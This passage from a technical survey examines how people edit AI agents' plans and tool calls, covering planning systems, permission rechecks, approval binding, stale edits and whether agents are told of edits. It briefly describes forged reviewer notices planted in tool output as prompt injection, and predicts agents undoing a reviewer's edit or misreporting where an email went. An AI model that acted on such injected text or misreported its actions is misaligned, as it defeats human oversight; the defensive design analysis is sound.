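PASSAT, a tool motivated by the planning of special operations, lets the user write an outline and leave the program to complete it. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2003) call this outline a sketch in *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*. It may contain broad tasks, detailed tasks or tasks with some details missing. The program expands the sketch using templates, which are stored ways of carrying out a task, and the user chooses among the possible expansions.

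If no combination of templates can complete the sketch, the program identifies the problems and suggests repairs, and the user chooses among them. The edit therefore acts as a constraint unless it is infeasible, in which case the program makes a counterproposal.

PASSAT also lets users drop tasks, add others, or tell the program to ignore an unsatisfied constraint, because Myers and colleagues regard its templates as guidelines. They give three reasons a user might ignore a constraint: the user has newer information, the constraint is too strict for the situation, or the user wants to explore what would happen.

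The first reason applies when another job has already archived the shop's 2024 orders. The reviewer could tell the agent to ignore the missing archive for this deletion, and the rule would still protect later deletions. But if the reviewer is wrong about the other job, the shop will lose the orders.

### When the person's steps conflict

RADAR reverses the usual relationship, with the person writing the plan and the program offering support. Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR*, demonstrate it with a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona. They divide the plan into three consecutive parts:

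*π* = *π*ₑ · *π*ₕ · *π*ₛ

The chief has already sent out the steps in *π*ₑ and is now proposing those in *π*ₕ. The remaining steps, *π*ₛ, are undecided. The chief stays in charge because the chief is accountable for the outcome. Grover and colleagues contrast this with systems such as MAPGEN, where they see the planner as in control and the people as advisers, though MAPGEN's operators seldom leave the planner in control for long.

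An extended version, *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020), lets the chief respond to a suggested plan with a list of preferred steps in a preferred order. It compiles these steps into the planning problem by giving each one an extra effect that the plan must achieve, as in Behnke and colleagues' technique for forcing an action into a plan. But a dummy "discard" action can achieve the same effect at a much higher cost, so a planner looking for the lowest-cost plan will use the chief's steps where it can and discard the others.

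In their example, the chief wants to send both small and big fire engines, and to post on social media as well as address the press. In the program's model, the two kinds of engine can't go out together, and the post makes the address to the press impossible. The program can first explain this with the smallest set of facts that rules out the request. It then has three ways to continue:

- It can return the closest plan, which keeps two of the four steps and shows the discarded ones in red.
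- It can show the chief each conflicting pair and ask which step to drop.
- It can list the largest combinations of steps that work and let the chief choose one.

The first option is the least work for the chief, but the planner may keep the two steps that the chief cares about less. The other two options let the chief choose which steps to keep. Each took about 30 seconds for this example, and the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the request is possible but costs more than the original plan, the program reports the difference and the chief can still insist on the request.

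The accompanying study of 35 students tested the explanations but not the three ways of resolving a conflict. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 12 asked why the system hadn't suggested their own plan, and 20 asked why it had suggested the plan it did. Of those who received the information in two parts, starting with the flaw in their own plan, 83% accepted the system's suggestion, compared with 42% of those who received everything at once. The students chose which question to ask, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

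### Editing a plan while an agent is running it

The systems described so far have formal models of what actions do. A language model can plan for situations that nobody has modelled, but without a formal model, no program can prove that an edit is impossible. Two interfaces published in 2026 show how designers have adapted.

Like TaskVM, Plover works with agents that click and type in ordinary applications, but its users edit the agent's steps instead of the desired outcome. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, write the plan at time *t* as *P*ₜ = (*C*ₜ, *U*ₜ), where *C*ₜ contains the completed steps and *U*ₜ the pending ones. Every revision has to obey one rule:

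*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ

In Plover, the user can edit the pending steps, type an instruction or draw on the screenshot, for example to circle the right menu. The planner then changes one step, a short run of steps or all the remaining steps. Plover displays revisions that come from instructions and drawings as proposals beside the current plan, so the user can compare the two before approving the revision. It also proposes a recovery step on its own if the agent keeps repeating actions and the screen hardly changes.

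The rule protects the record of what happened but not the results. If the shop's agent has already run the edited export, Plover's planner can't change the record to show that it exported all 12,000 orders, but it could still add a step that overwrites the file. The rule also doesn't cover changes a person makes by taking over the mouse. These affect the application, but Plover doesn't yet add them to the plan.

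Venkatesan and colleagues tested Plover on 38 difficult computer tasks. Working alone, the agent failed or only partly succeeded at 26 of them. The first author then repeated those 26 tasks and stepped in when the agent went wrong, about twice per task. With this help, the agent did better on 23 of them, completing 17 and partly completing 6. The researchers call the result an upper bound on what plan editing can recover, because an expert who knew the system made the corrections. They didn't rerun the 26 tasks without help, so some of the improvement may have been luck.

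Small mistakes, such as choosing the wrong cell or misreading a dialog box, were usually easy to correct. But in two of the three tasks that still failed, the agent had divided the work badly at the start, and later steps had built on the mistake. Editing the remaining steps couldn't fix this, and the researchers suggest that such tasks need intervention during planning.

### Editing one part of a plan

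AMBIPOM is for plans that divide work among several specialised agents. It displays a plan as a graph, with a box for each subtask and lines that show which results each subtask needs. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, give a separate update rule for each kind of edit, where Δ is the user's change:

| Edit | New plan |
|---|---|
| The user changes the graph directly | *P*′ = apply(*P*, Δ) |
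| The user gives feedback on the whole plan | *P*′ = planner(*P*, Δ) |
| The user selects a part *S* and gives feedback on it | *P*′ = planner(*S*, Δ) ⊕ (*P* \ *S*) |

The first rule is substitution, without a language model. The second lets the model rewrite everything. Under the third, the model rewrites only the selected part, and the program joins it (⊕) to the unchanged rest. The new part must accept the same inputs and produce the same outputs as the old one. Users can also merge several subtasks or split one, with or without the model's help.

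Thirteen people from an industry research lab used AMBIPOM to correct faulty plans for questions such as the average number of chapters in the *Harry Potter* books. Each also used a simpler version with only direct edits and feedback on the whole plan. The extra tools made direct editing feel less demanding, with an average effort score of 3.9 instead of 4.4, but the results were no better. Participants reached the right answer in 33 of 52 tasks with the full version, compared with 37 of 52 with the simpler one, and performed more editing operations, about 45 per task instead of 30.

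Most participants combined methods, using text for broad changes and direct edits for details. They found that direct edits matched their intentions more closely, and one compared giving feedback on the whole plan to rolling dice. As the sessions went on, they trusted the model's merges and splits more and checked them less, eventually accepting results that merely looked plausible. The sample was small, and most participants were experienced users of language models, so the problem may be worse for other people.

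He and colleagues tested the model without users on a separate benchmark. They damaged 200 correct plans in known ways to make 1,150 cases, then gave the model instructions for undoing the damage. When the feedback was on a selected part of the plan, every other step stayed unchanged, as intended. This was only a small gain in stability, because the model left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average even when it rewrote the whole plan.

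The restriction also reduced accuracy on arithmetic problems. Plans revised as a whole gave the right answer 84% of the time, compared with about 55% for plans revised in part. Partial revision did slightly better when a subtask needed rewording, but when a subtask was missing, it succeeded only 13% of the time, compared with 86% for whole-plan revision. Showing the model the full plan, while still letting it change only the selected part, raised the overall accuracy of partial revision to 66%. The planner was GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to them.

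The cutoff edit would expose a weakness that a better model alone can't fix. If the reviewer selects only the export step, the revised step still takes a date and produces a file, so it fits the rest of the plan. Checking its input and output this way wouldn't reveal that the file is missing the 2024 orders, and a model that sees only the selected step can't know that a later step deletes them.

The table compares these systems with the five meanings of an edit. Several combine two meanings or switch between them when an edit is impossible.

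| System | Closest meaning of an edit | What the program may change by itself | What happens to an impossible edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPGEN | Constraint during the move, preference afterwards | The times of other activities | The move stops at the last legal time |
| Barrett and Starbird's commands | Constraint, or substitution when the user turns enforcement off | The times of activities linked by enforced constraints | The move stops or the command fails until the user relaxes enforcement |
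| TRIPS | Constraint, or a change of goal | As little as possible, but the whole plan if necessary | The person and the program continue the conversation |
| PASSAT | Constraint, then counterproposal | Tasks and details missing from the sketch | The program suggests repairs, and the user picks one or overrides the constraint |
| RADAR-X | Counterproposal, with the edit as evidence of preferences | Steps the user didn't specify and, in the closest plan, some that the user did | The program explains the conflict, then offers the closest plan or a choice |
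| Plover | Rejection with instruction | Pending steps, shown as a proposal | If the agent gets stuck, the program proposes a recovery step |
| AMBIPOM, direct edits | Substitution | Nothing | The edit stands as the user made it |
| AMBIPOM, text feedback | Rejection with instruction | The selected part or the whole plan | A revised part that no longer fits its inputs and outputs can't rejoin the plan |

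## Rechecking safety, permission and timing

An edit can leave a plan valid and still produce an action that nobody has authorised. For example, the recipient edit sends the archive to the outside accountant instead of finance. Suppose the shop lets its agent email colleagues freely but restricts what may leave the company. If the software checked the email before the reviewer saw it, the email passed because it was going to finance, so that check doesn't establish that the agent may send it to the accountant.

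The outcome of a check, *ok*(*a*, *K*, *s*), depends on the action *a*, the set of permissions in use *K* and the state of the world *s* at the time. An edit replaces *a* with *a*′. It may also change *K*, if the reviewer's permissions count, and *s* can change while the reviewer is thinking.

### Checking before or after the edit

Some software checks *a*, lets the reviewer edit it, and runs *a*′ without checking again. The early check spares the reviewer from reading proposals that the rules forbid, but it can't catch problems that the edit introduces. A check after the edit catches the accountant's address. Since rules are quick to apply, software can check both before and after the edit.

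Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rechecks changes made by a *hook*, which is the developer's own code running at a set point, such as just before a tool call. Anthropic specifies that permission rules apply to the input the hook returns, not to the input the model wrote. A change made by a person may not be rechecked. In Anthropic's description of the permission system, the last of six steps is a function that can consult the user, and no check is listed after it. A developer who lets users change an address at this step should add a check.

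Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which another model reviews calls in place of the user. If a hook changes a call after this review, Claude Code can deny the changed call, and the agent can then submit it as its own proposal. If the agent repeats the changed input exactly, the hook runs again and may still block the call, but the software drops any further changes the hook makes. Otherwise, edits and checks could trigger each other indefinitely. Whatever order a designer chooses for edits and checks, the action that runs should be identical to the last one that passed.

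If *a*′ fails the recheck, the software should report the error to the reviewer rather than the agent, because the agent may try to fix it by putting finance's address back.

Rechecking whether a call needs review can also go wrong. LangChain lets developers set a condition for pausing a call, and it evaluates the condition again when the run resumes. If the condition no longer requires a pause, the tool runs and the software ignores the reviewer's reply, even a rejection. Suppose the shop pauses only exports of more than 10,000 orders. The agent's export covers 12,000, so it pauses, and the reviewer changes the export's cutoff. Meanwhile, a colleague moves 3,000 of the orders to another table, leaving 9,000. The condition is now false, so the agent's original export runs when the run resumes. LangChain therefore tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the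 same call.

### What a schema check establishes

In its per-call mode, LangChain checks edits against a schema unless the developer described the arguments with a raw JSON schema instead of a Pydantic model (a Python class that defines the fields and their types). LangChain shows a raw JSON schema to the reviewer but doesn't enforce it.

The software also ignores any argument that the tool doesn't declare. If the reviewer adds a `password` argument to protect the archive, but the email tool has no such argument, the accountant receives an unprotected file and nobody sees an error.

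An invalid answer sent alone does no harm, because the software identifies the faulty field, saves nothing and lets the reviewer try again. But when several answers are sent together and one is invalid, the tools for the others can run while their calls still appear to be pending, and answering those calls again runs those tools a second time. Suppose the agent proposes repair B's second export, which appends the 2024 orders to the archive, and an email telling finance to expect the file. The reviewer approves the export but leaves a required field out of the edited email. If the reviewer then corrects the email and resubmits both answers, the archive may contain the 2024 orders twice. LangChain recommends checking the answers against the schema first or sending them one at a time.

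Passing the schema check means that the tool can read the call, but the check doesn't cover the call's consequences. It accepts either finance's address or the accountant's, because both are strings.

### Whose permissions the edited action uses

Agents often have their own accounts. If *a*′ runs under the agent's permissions, and the agent may email only colleagues, the recipient edit fails even if the reviewer is allowed to email the accountant. If *a*′ runs under the reviewer's permissions, the email goes out, but those permissions also cover the parts of the call that the agent chose. If the agent had attached the wrong file, that file would leave the company under the reviewer's permissions.

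A reviewer may also have fewer permissions than the agent. Suppose an employee who reviews exports can't read the payroll table, but the agent's database account can. By changing `orders` to `payroll` in a proposed export, the employee could get the agent to fetch the payroll data. This is a form of the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with more authority than its caller misuses that authority on the caller's behalf.

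Tallam addresses the problem by representing authority as a chain of delegations. If *K*ᵢ is the set of permissions at one link, the next link can receive only a subset of it:

*K*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *K*ᵢ

The agent can then use only the permissions that every link in the chain has. Tallam's "modify" operation can rewrite an action without altering this chain, so *a*′ gets no more authority than *a* had. This limit would stop the email to the accountant if the agent lacks permission to send it, but it wouldn't stop the payroll export unless the reviewer also counts as a link.

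A rule that covers both cases is that an edit shouldn't widen authority unless the reviewer holds the wider authority and grants it explicitly. For this purpose, using the agent's account to do something the reviewer may not do also counts as widening. The recipient edit would work like this:

| May the agent email outsiders? | May the reviewer? | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The email goes to the accountant |
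| Yes | No | The software blocks the edit, because the reviewer would be borrowing the agent's permission |
| No | Yes | The software asks the reviewer for a one-time grant |
| No | No | Someone who holds the permission has to grant it |

A reviewer would give an explicit grant in answer to a question such as "The accountant is outside the company. May the agent send this file there once?" *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) requires the grant to match every argument the person approved, except any that it explicitly leaves open within a limit. The grant also expires and has a maximum number of uses. By contrast, Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has an optional "trust" reply that approves the current call and every later call to the same tool in that session. A reviewer who gave this reply for an email to finance would also have approved the agent's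 later emails in that session, whoever the recipient.

The rule is arguably too strict. A reviewer who types in the accountant's address has already made their wishes clear, and asking again may just teach people to click "yes". The reviewer could also download the archive and send it from their own account, where the agent's log wouldn't record it.

These objections are strongest when the reviewer can see from the edit that it needs wider authority. Changing a folder from `archive/` to `shared/` looks harmless, but it sends the orders outside the company if a supplier can read `shared/`. One compromise is to treat the edit itself as granting permission if the reviewer holds that permission and the screen clearly marks the new address as external. Otherwise, the software would ask for permission separately.

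### Limits a reviewer can or can't override

Some limits are supposed to hold no matter who gives the order. In fly-by-wire airliners, for example, computers process the pilot's inputs before they reach the surfaces that steer the aircraft, and can prevent stalls or very steep turns. Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether pilots should be able to override such limits.

Airbus uses hard limits in normal operation. The aircraft won't bank beyond about 67 degrees, however far the pilot pushes the sidestick. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. The controls resist beyond about 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who applies enough force can go further.

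The argument for hard limits is that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull back fully and get the steepest safe climb, without having to feel for the edge of a stall. The argument for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency, and overstressing an aircraft is better than hitting the ground. In 1985, the crew of China Airlines Flight 006 pulled a Boeing 747 out of a dive at around 5 g, about twice its design limit. The example isn't decisive, though, because hard limits might have prevented the dive.

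Hard limits also depend on accurate measurements. In 2014, frozen sensors caused the stall protection on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 to push the nose down when there was no danger of a stall, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet.

Agent software can have both kinds of limit. In Claude Code, a *deny rule* blocks a matching call, and an *ask rule* sends a matching call to a person for confirmation. Both rules apply even in the mode that otherwise approves almost everything.

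The shop should have a hard limit against deleting an order that exists nowhere else, because the loss would be permanent and an archiving job has no reason to cause it. A record that omits last month's archive is the equivalent of a frozen sensor here. The reviewer should be able to correct that record but not turn off the limit.

A ban on external recipients should be a soft limit that can be overridden, since businesses often have good reasons to send data to outsiders. Pilots of Boeing planes have to keep pushing on the controls to stay beyond a flight limit. Overriding the agent's ban could similarly take deliberate effort, by requiring a stated reason and applying to only one call.

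### Filters that change an edit

When someone crosses a hard limit, the software can refuse the action or replace it with the nearest safe one. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, call a program that does this at runtime a *safety filter* or *shield*. One common kind chooses

*u*\* = argmin *d*(*u*, *a*′), over all *u* in *S*(*s*)

where *S*(*s*) is the set of safe actions in state *s* and *d* measures how much two actions differ. If *a*′ is safe, it passes through unchanged. A safe action must also leave some safe way to continue, or the filter could let a car accelerate until it was too late to brake.

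The nearest safe tool call is often hard to define, unlike the nearest safe speed or angle. If the shop forbids external recipients, a filter that compares spellings might send the archive to a colleague whose address resembles the accountant's. A filter that falls back on the agent's earlier choice would send it to finance and undo the human's edit.

The cutoff edit is harder to judge. The filter would let the edited export run, because the shop can still avoid a loss by not deleting the 2024 orders. At step 3, the nearest safe deletion is probably one that stops at 1 January 2024, so the filter would carry out repair A. No orders would be lost, but nobody would have decided to keep the 2024 orders in the database.

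A filter that alters a human's edit produces an action that neither the agent nor the reviewer chose. In a moving vehicle there may be no time to consult anyone, but an agent paused for review has time, so its filter should offer the reviewer the safe alternative as a counterproposal. NASA's MAPGEN came close to this by letting users see a limit take effect. When they dragged an activity, it stopped at its last legal time.

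### When the world changes during a review

A reviewer may take a long time to answer. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, the function that consults the user can stay pending indefinitely. Developers can also defer a call, which lets the program exit and resume later. Anthropic sets no timeout for a deferred call, and the saved session stays on disk for 30 days by default.

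Suppose the shop's agent pauses before sending the email, and the reviewer returns three weeks later to change the recipient. By then, another job has overwritten `orders_archive.csv`. The accountant receives the wrong file, even though the reviewer chose or accepted every argument in the call. This is a *stale edit*, one based on a plan or a state of the world that has since changed.

Security engineers call the underlying weakness *time-of-check to time-of-use*. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 tasks to study it in language-model agents. They tested three remedies: rewriting prompts, monitoring the state for changes, and combining tools so that the check and the action happen in one call. Together, these reduced the rate of these vulnerabilities in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%.

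Fusing tools would also help the shop because a single tool could export, check and delete the orders using one cutoff date. Changing that date would affect both the export and the deletion, so the cutoff edit could not lose the 2024 orders. But the reviewer could no longer inspect the archive before the deletion.

The gap can also occur within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies cases where a web page changes after a browser agent picks a target but before its click takes effect. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that that paper found the problem in ten open-source browser agents. Human review could lengthen the gap from moments to hours.

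TaskVM, the prototype that lets users edit a desired state, gives each run an *epoch* number, which increases whenever the user pauses the run and revises the task. A proposal can run only in the epoch in which it was made, so a revision blocks the agent's older proposals. If the model is composing the old deletion when the user changes the cutoff, the software discards that deletion before it reaches the database. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't reverse actions the agent has already sent.

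The epoch counts only the user's revisions, so it doesn't change when a colleague overwrites the archive. TaskVM separately marks outside changes as conflicts for the user to resolve. To detect a stale edit, software could store the plan version the reviewer saw and the facts the edit relied on. It shouldn't compare the whole database, since new orders arrive all day and would invalidate every edit. For the email, it would only need to confirm that the file is unchanged and that the accountant still works for the shop.

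### Approvals tied to exact arguments

Under European payment rules, the code that confirms a remote payment is valid only for that payment's amount and payee. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same principle to agents. Their gateway, a program running on a different machine from the agent, converts a tool call into a standard description Δ and calculates a short fingerprint, *h* = *H*(Δ). The user's phone signs a message that includes *h*, and the gateway runs only the call it stored. If the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, the fingerprints don't match and nothing runs.

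Under this design, the signature has to come after the edit, because a signature for the email to finance can't authorise one to the accountant. The software should also rebuild the approval screen from *a*′, since the agent's summary may still name finance. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as automated approvers. When the screen came from the call instead of the agent's description, the models caught 98% of attacks, up from 30%, but they also refused 16% of harmless calls that resembled attacks. The experiment didn't include human reviewers.

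Existing software often binds an approval less tightly to the call that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent toolkits, treating an approver's own edits as legitimate. They could measure this binding in eight approval mechanisms, and four of those allowed something other than the approver's edits to change the call between approval and execution.

An approval can also cover a range of actions. In the Agent Payments Protocol, published by Google, a user signs a *mandate* that limits what an agent may buy, from whom and for how much. An edit needs a new signature only if it goes outside those limits. When Kodathala and colleagues tested version 0.2.0, the protocol's checks rejected every attempt to switch the payee or disguise the amount. A limit on total spending holds only if the software using the protocol adds up earlier payments.

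*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, has an optional permit that matches one exact operation and its arguments. The permit works only once, even if the tool fails. For example, if a mail server reports an error, the agent needs a new permit before trying again. This is inconvenient, but it can prevent a duplicate email when the server delivered the message despite the error.

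However, locking a call's arguments doesn't keep its approval up to date. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of the call, including its risk assessment, and restores it after approval so that the arguments can't change in the meantime. If a reviewer edited the recipient in that snapshot, the saved assessment would still describe an email to finance, and the software would have to recalculate it.

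*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ties approvals to the state of the task as well. Its system, EffectMatch, voids an approval if the target, a value, the plan or the relevant state changes. In the paper's example, someone approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, so the approval no longer counts. For the shop, the cutoff edit would cancel any earlier approval of the deletion, and the reviewer would have to approve step 3 again. That second approval is useful here, though it would be a nuisance after a harmless edit.

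EffectMatch also compares what an action does with what the reviewer approved. With a suitable database, it runs the action in a transaction, inspects the changes, and reverses them if they don't match. In tests on twelve business tasks, it rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and deliberately introduced fault, and it allowed every correct run. But if the reviewer approved "delete 12,000 orders", deleting all 12,000 counts as a match even if no copy remains. The approval therefore also has to include the preserved fact that every order still exists somewhere.

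### Editing a plan midway

When an edit arrives after some steps have run, the agent may need to undo their effects. TaskVM sorts actions into three classes. *Reversible* actions, such as clearing a draft, leave no trace once undone. *Compensatable* actions have lasting effects that another action can counterbalance; for example, an agent can send a cancellation after a mistaken notification. *Irreversible* actions, such as completing a financial settlement, can be neither undone nor counterbalanced.

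In the shop, moving the archive to another folder is usually reversible. If the reviewer changes the recipient after the agent has emailed finance, the agent can ask finance to delete the file but can't make them forget what they read. Deleting the orders is compensatable under the original plan because the shop could import all 12,000 from the archive. After the cutoff edit, the deletion is irreversible for the 5,000 orders from 2024.

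An edit to one step can therefore change the class of another. Tallam's architecture classifies actions when someone writes the policy and requires explicit authorisation for those that can't be compensated. If the shop had labelled deletion "compensatable" on the assumption that a full archive existed, the label would be wrong by the time the agent reached step 3. The software should reclassify deletion after each edit, based on the archive's actual contents.

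When a user asks to go back, TaskVM previews which steps it can restore and marks those it can't. When the goal changes, it keeps completed work that is still valid and replans only the affected steps. In the benchmark, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that tested this. The two comparison agents had no command for restoring a state and failed in all of their trials (three for one agent, five for the other).

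An edit may also arrive while a step is in progress. If the agent has sent the email to finance but the mail server hasn't replied, the software can't determine whether the edit changes a future action or a completed one. EffectMatch classifies an unconfirmed result as indeterminate and stops later steps from continuing automatically. The shop's agent should establish whether the first email went through before sending the archive to the accountant. Otherwise, finance and the accountant may both receive a file that the reviewer meant for only one of them.

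## What the agent is told about the edit

After an edited action runs, there are two versions of the step, the one the agent proposed and the one that ran. The reviewer has seen both, but the model has only its *context*, the text the software supplies before each call, so the software has to choose which version the context contains.

Let *o*′ be the result of running *a*′. The software can present the step in three ways:

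- *Silent substitution* shows the model (*a*, *o*′), its original call followed by the result of the edited one.
- *Rewritten history* shows (*a*′, *o*′), as if the agent had proposed the edited call itself.
- *Disclosed edit* shows (*a*, *n*, *o*′), where *n* is an edit notice explaining that *a*′ ran instead of *a*.

### What agent software does now

In May 2026, Anthropic's guide to approvals said that when a user chooses "approve with changes", Claude sees the result "but isn't told you changed anything". The guide recommended this for sanitising inputs, adding constraints and limiting access, and its sample code redirected shell commands from the folder `/tmp` to `/tmp/sandbox`. In November, Anthropic still offered "approve with changes" for sanitising inputs and adding constraints.

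The result of the call can still reveal the edit. In a similar example from Anthropic, a hook redirects file writes to a sandbox folder, so the result names the new path instead of the one Claude requested. A developer could hide this too, by using another hook to replace the tool's output before the model receives it. Or the developer could disclose the edit by having a hook add an explanation to the context.

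Tallam's architecture for governing agents rewrites the agent's history. Its "modify" operation returns *a*′ to the agent "as if it had been the original", and the agent's later reasoning uses *a*′. In Tallam's example, the software replaces a sensitive identifier in a call with a token that stands for it. The software normally makes such changes by policy, but it can also refer the decision to a person, who may answer with a modification. The architecture keeps a separate, tamper-evident record of every decision, so an auditor can find changes that are missing from the agent's history.

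In cloud sessions of Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products, hooks can no longer replace the user's answers to Claude's questions or the plan in the result Claude receives when it leaves planning mode. Anthropic says Claude reads the original answers and plan.

LangChain discloses edits by default. It leaves the original call in the model's message and puts a notice before the tool's result. It uses the notice to tell the model that a human reviewer replaced the call, that this was intentional and authorised, and that the model should not reissue the original. The notice also lists the tool and arguments that ran. Developers can reword or remove the notice. If they remove it, the substitution is silent, because the original call stays in the record.

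Several other kits let developers change a call but don't determine what the model learns about the change. Letta's *Permissions* describes how an approval can include new arguments, for example to give a shell command a 30-second time limit. A denial can include a message, but the documentation describes no message for an edit and doesn't specify whether the model learns of the change. Snowflake's kit has one field for changing the input before a tool runs and another for adding context afterwards, so a developer who wants to tell the model about the change has to use both. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. According to a user's forum post, *preToolUse*, the hook that runs before a tool call in Cursor has separate fields for the changed input, a message to the user and a message to the agent.

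Another post on Cursor's forum, *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*, reports the opposite failure, in which Cursor ignored a hook's changes to file-writing calls. If the same thing happened to the path edit, the agent's record would be right, but the reviewer would wrongly believe the edit had been applied. An edit notice should therefore report the call that the software ran, not the one the reviewer submitted.

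### The path edit at step 2

The path edit moves the shop's archive to the `archive/` folder, and step 2 then checks that the file opens. The following is a prediction based on what the context contains under each design, not a measurement.

Under silent substitution, the wording of the export tool's result matters a lot. Suppose the tool returns only "Exported 12,000 orders". The context then contains a call that writes to the old path and a success message, so the model will check the old path and get an error, unless an old file there again hides the problem. After an error, the model may well run the same export again. If the software pauses that call, the reviewer sees the proposal they have just corrected. Correcting it again leads to the same error, and approving it leaves the shop with two archives.

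If the result names the new path, the model can check the right file. But nothing in the context indicates that a person chose the new folder, so the model might treat the new path as a fault in the tool and move the file back.

With rewritten history, step 2 will probably go smoothly, because the only export in the context uses the new path. But if the agent wrote out its plan beforehand, with the old path in steps 2 and 4, the plan no longer matches the call, and the model may treat the call as its own mistake. It may also tell the user that it chose the folder.

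Rewriting the history is riskier with the cutoff edit, because it makes the reviewer's decision look like the agent's own choice, which the agent may then reverse. The context would show an agent that planned to archive all orders from before 2025 but exported only those from before 2024. If the agent had really made that mistake, it should export the orders again with the 2025 date, but here that would undo the reviewer's edit. MAPGEN avoided such confusion by recording where each constraint came from.

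When the edit is disclosed, the notice gives the new path, so the model can check the right file and report its location correctly. The instruction not to reissue the original call should also discourage a second export. It doesn't guarantee this, which is why LangChain still advises reviewers to keep their edits small.

The risk is probably highest when the edit switches to a different tool, which LangChain's default mode allows. Suppose the reviewer changes a deletion to an export, and the developer has removed the notice. The context then contains a request to delete orders, followed by a report that 12,000 orders were exported. Since the orders are still in the database, the model will probably request the deletion again.

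An agent that isn't told about an edit can also make false statements, even when the run succeeds. After the recipient edit, if the mail tool returns only "Message sent", the agent will tell the shop that finance has the archive, although it went to the accountant. If the tool returns the accountant's address, the agent may conclude that the email went to the wrong address and send the file to finance after all.

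### When silence is reasonable

Silent substitution works best when the software applies the same change everywhere. If it redirects every reference to `/tmp` into the sandbox, the agent can write a file, read it back and delete it without needing the real location. If the software also translates the paths in the results, the agent's history is consistent, although the paths in it are wrong.

A reviewer's edit nearly always changes one call without changing the later calls that refer to the same thing. Anthropic's sample code for approvals can cause the same problem because it changes only shell commands. If the agent creates a file in `/tmp` with a shell command and then tries to open it with the separate file-reading tool, the second call looks in the original folder and finds nothing.

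Secrecy is a better reason for not disclosing an edit. Anthropic lists adding credentials among the uses of hooks, and the model doesn't need to read a password that the software inserts into a call. Silence hides the password because it appears only in the edited call, *a*′. LangChain's default notice would reveal it, since the notice prints the arguments that ran. In Tallam's example, the sensitive identifier is in the agent's original call, *a*, so leaving that call in the context would expose the identifier to every later step. Rewriting the context hides *a*. Disclosing the edit reveals both calls unless the software removes the sensitive parts.

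Developers may also want to avoid distracting the model with a notice of the edit, which takes up space in the context and could prompt the model to reconsider a decision the reviewer regards as settled. For a routine change, such as adding a time limit to a command, telling the model may do more harm than good.

These arguments apply mainly to changes that no later step depends on, or that the software handles consistently. Most human edits are different because the reviewer has made a decision about the task, and the agent may need to carry it through to other steps. The agent may also have information that the reviewer lacks. After the cutoff edit, it could warn that step 3 will delete 5,000 orders that are not in the archive, but only if it learns that the export changed.

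The software can also avoid two histories by asking the agent to propose *a*′ itself, as Claude Code's auto mode does when it denies a call that a hook has changed. The proposed and executed calls are then identical, and the denial in the context helps explain why the agent changed its proposal. The disadvantage is an extra round, in which the model may propose something else.

### Writing the notice

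The wording of a notice can affect whether the model accepts it. Anthropic advises developers to write added context as statements of fact, such as "The deployment target is production". Text that reads like a command from outside the conversation can trigger Claude's defences against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Claude then shows the text to the user instead of treating it as context. LangChain's notice mixes facts with a command, "Do not re-issue your original call". A notice of the path edit that states only facts could be "Before the export ran, the reviewer changed its path from `orders_archive.csv` to `archive/orders_archive.csv`."

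The position of the notice matters for the same reason. LangChain puts it in the same message as the tool's output, and an attacker may control part of that output. A web page could contain a forged notice that a reviewer had replaced the agent's call and authorised a different one. Software can reduce this risk by delivering notices through a channel that tools can't write to. Claude Code wraps context from hooks in a marked block and disables any copies of the marker inside the text.

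A notice should also be short. LangChain's version repeats every argument, including the full content of a file if the edited call writes one, so the model must compare the two calls to find what changed. Claude Code saves any piece of hook context longer than 10,000 characters to a file and gives the model only the file's location and a preview of up to 2,000 characters. Listing only the arguments the reviewer changed would usually keep the notice under this limit and make the edit easier to spot.

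LangChain's notice leaves out the reviewer's reason. A reviewer who rejects a call can attach a message, but LangChain's format for an edit contains only the new call. A reviewer who narrows the export because another job has already archived the 2024 orders can't say so in the edit. They could reject the call and explain, which requires another round, or send the agent a separate message. The reason would often be more useful than the new date alone, because the agent could use it to work out whether step 3 needs to change.

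The notice should also correctly identify who or what intervened. In earlier versions of Claude Code, if a hook took too long to respond, the software blocked the call and incorrectly reported to Claude that the user had rejected it. Unattended sessions then stopped and waited for user input. The software now normally reports that the hook timed out, and the agent continues. The model could be misled in the same way if it mistook an automatic change for a person's decision, or a person's decision for an automatic change. Accurate notices also make it easier to establish later who decided what, or which action to credit in training.

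### Do agents follow the plans they are given?

Telling the agent about an edit helps only if the agent acts on what it reads. Two studies from 2026 examine whether agents follow a plan in their context. Neither tests human edits directly, so they can't show which of the three designs works best. A direct test would apply the same edits in the same tasks under each design and count how often the agent repeats its original call, undoes the edit or misreports what happened.

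*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software bugs. The runs used GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. The other seven settings left out the plan, changed it by removing, adding or reordering steps, or repeated it during the run.

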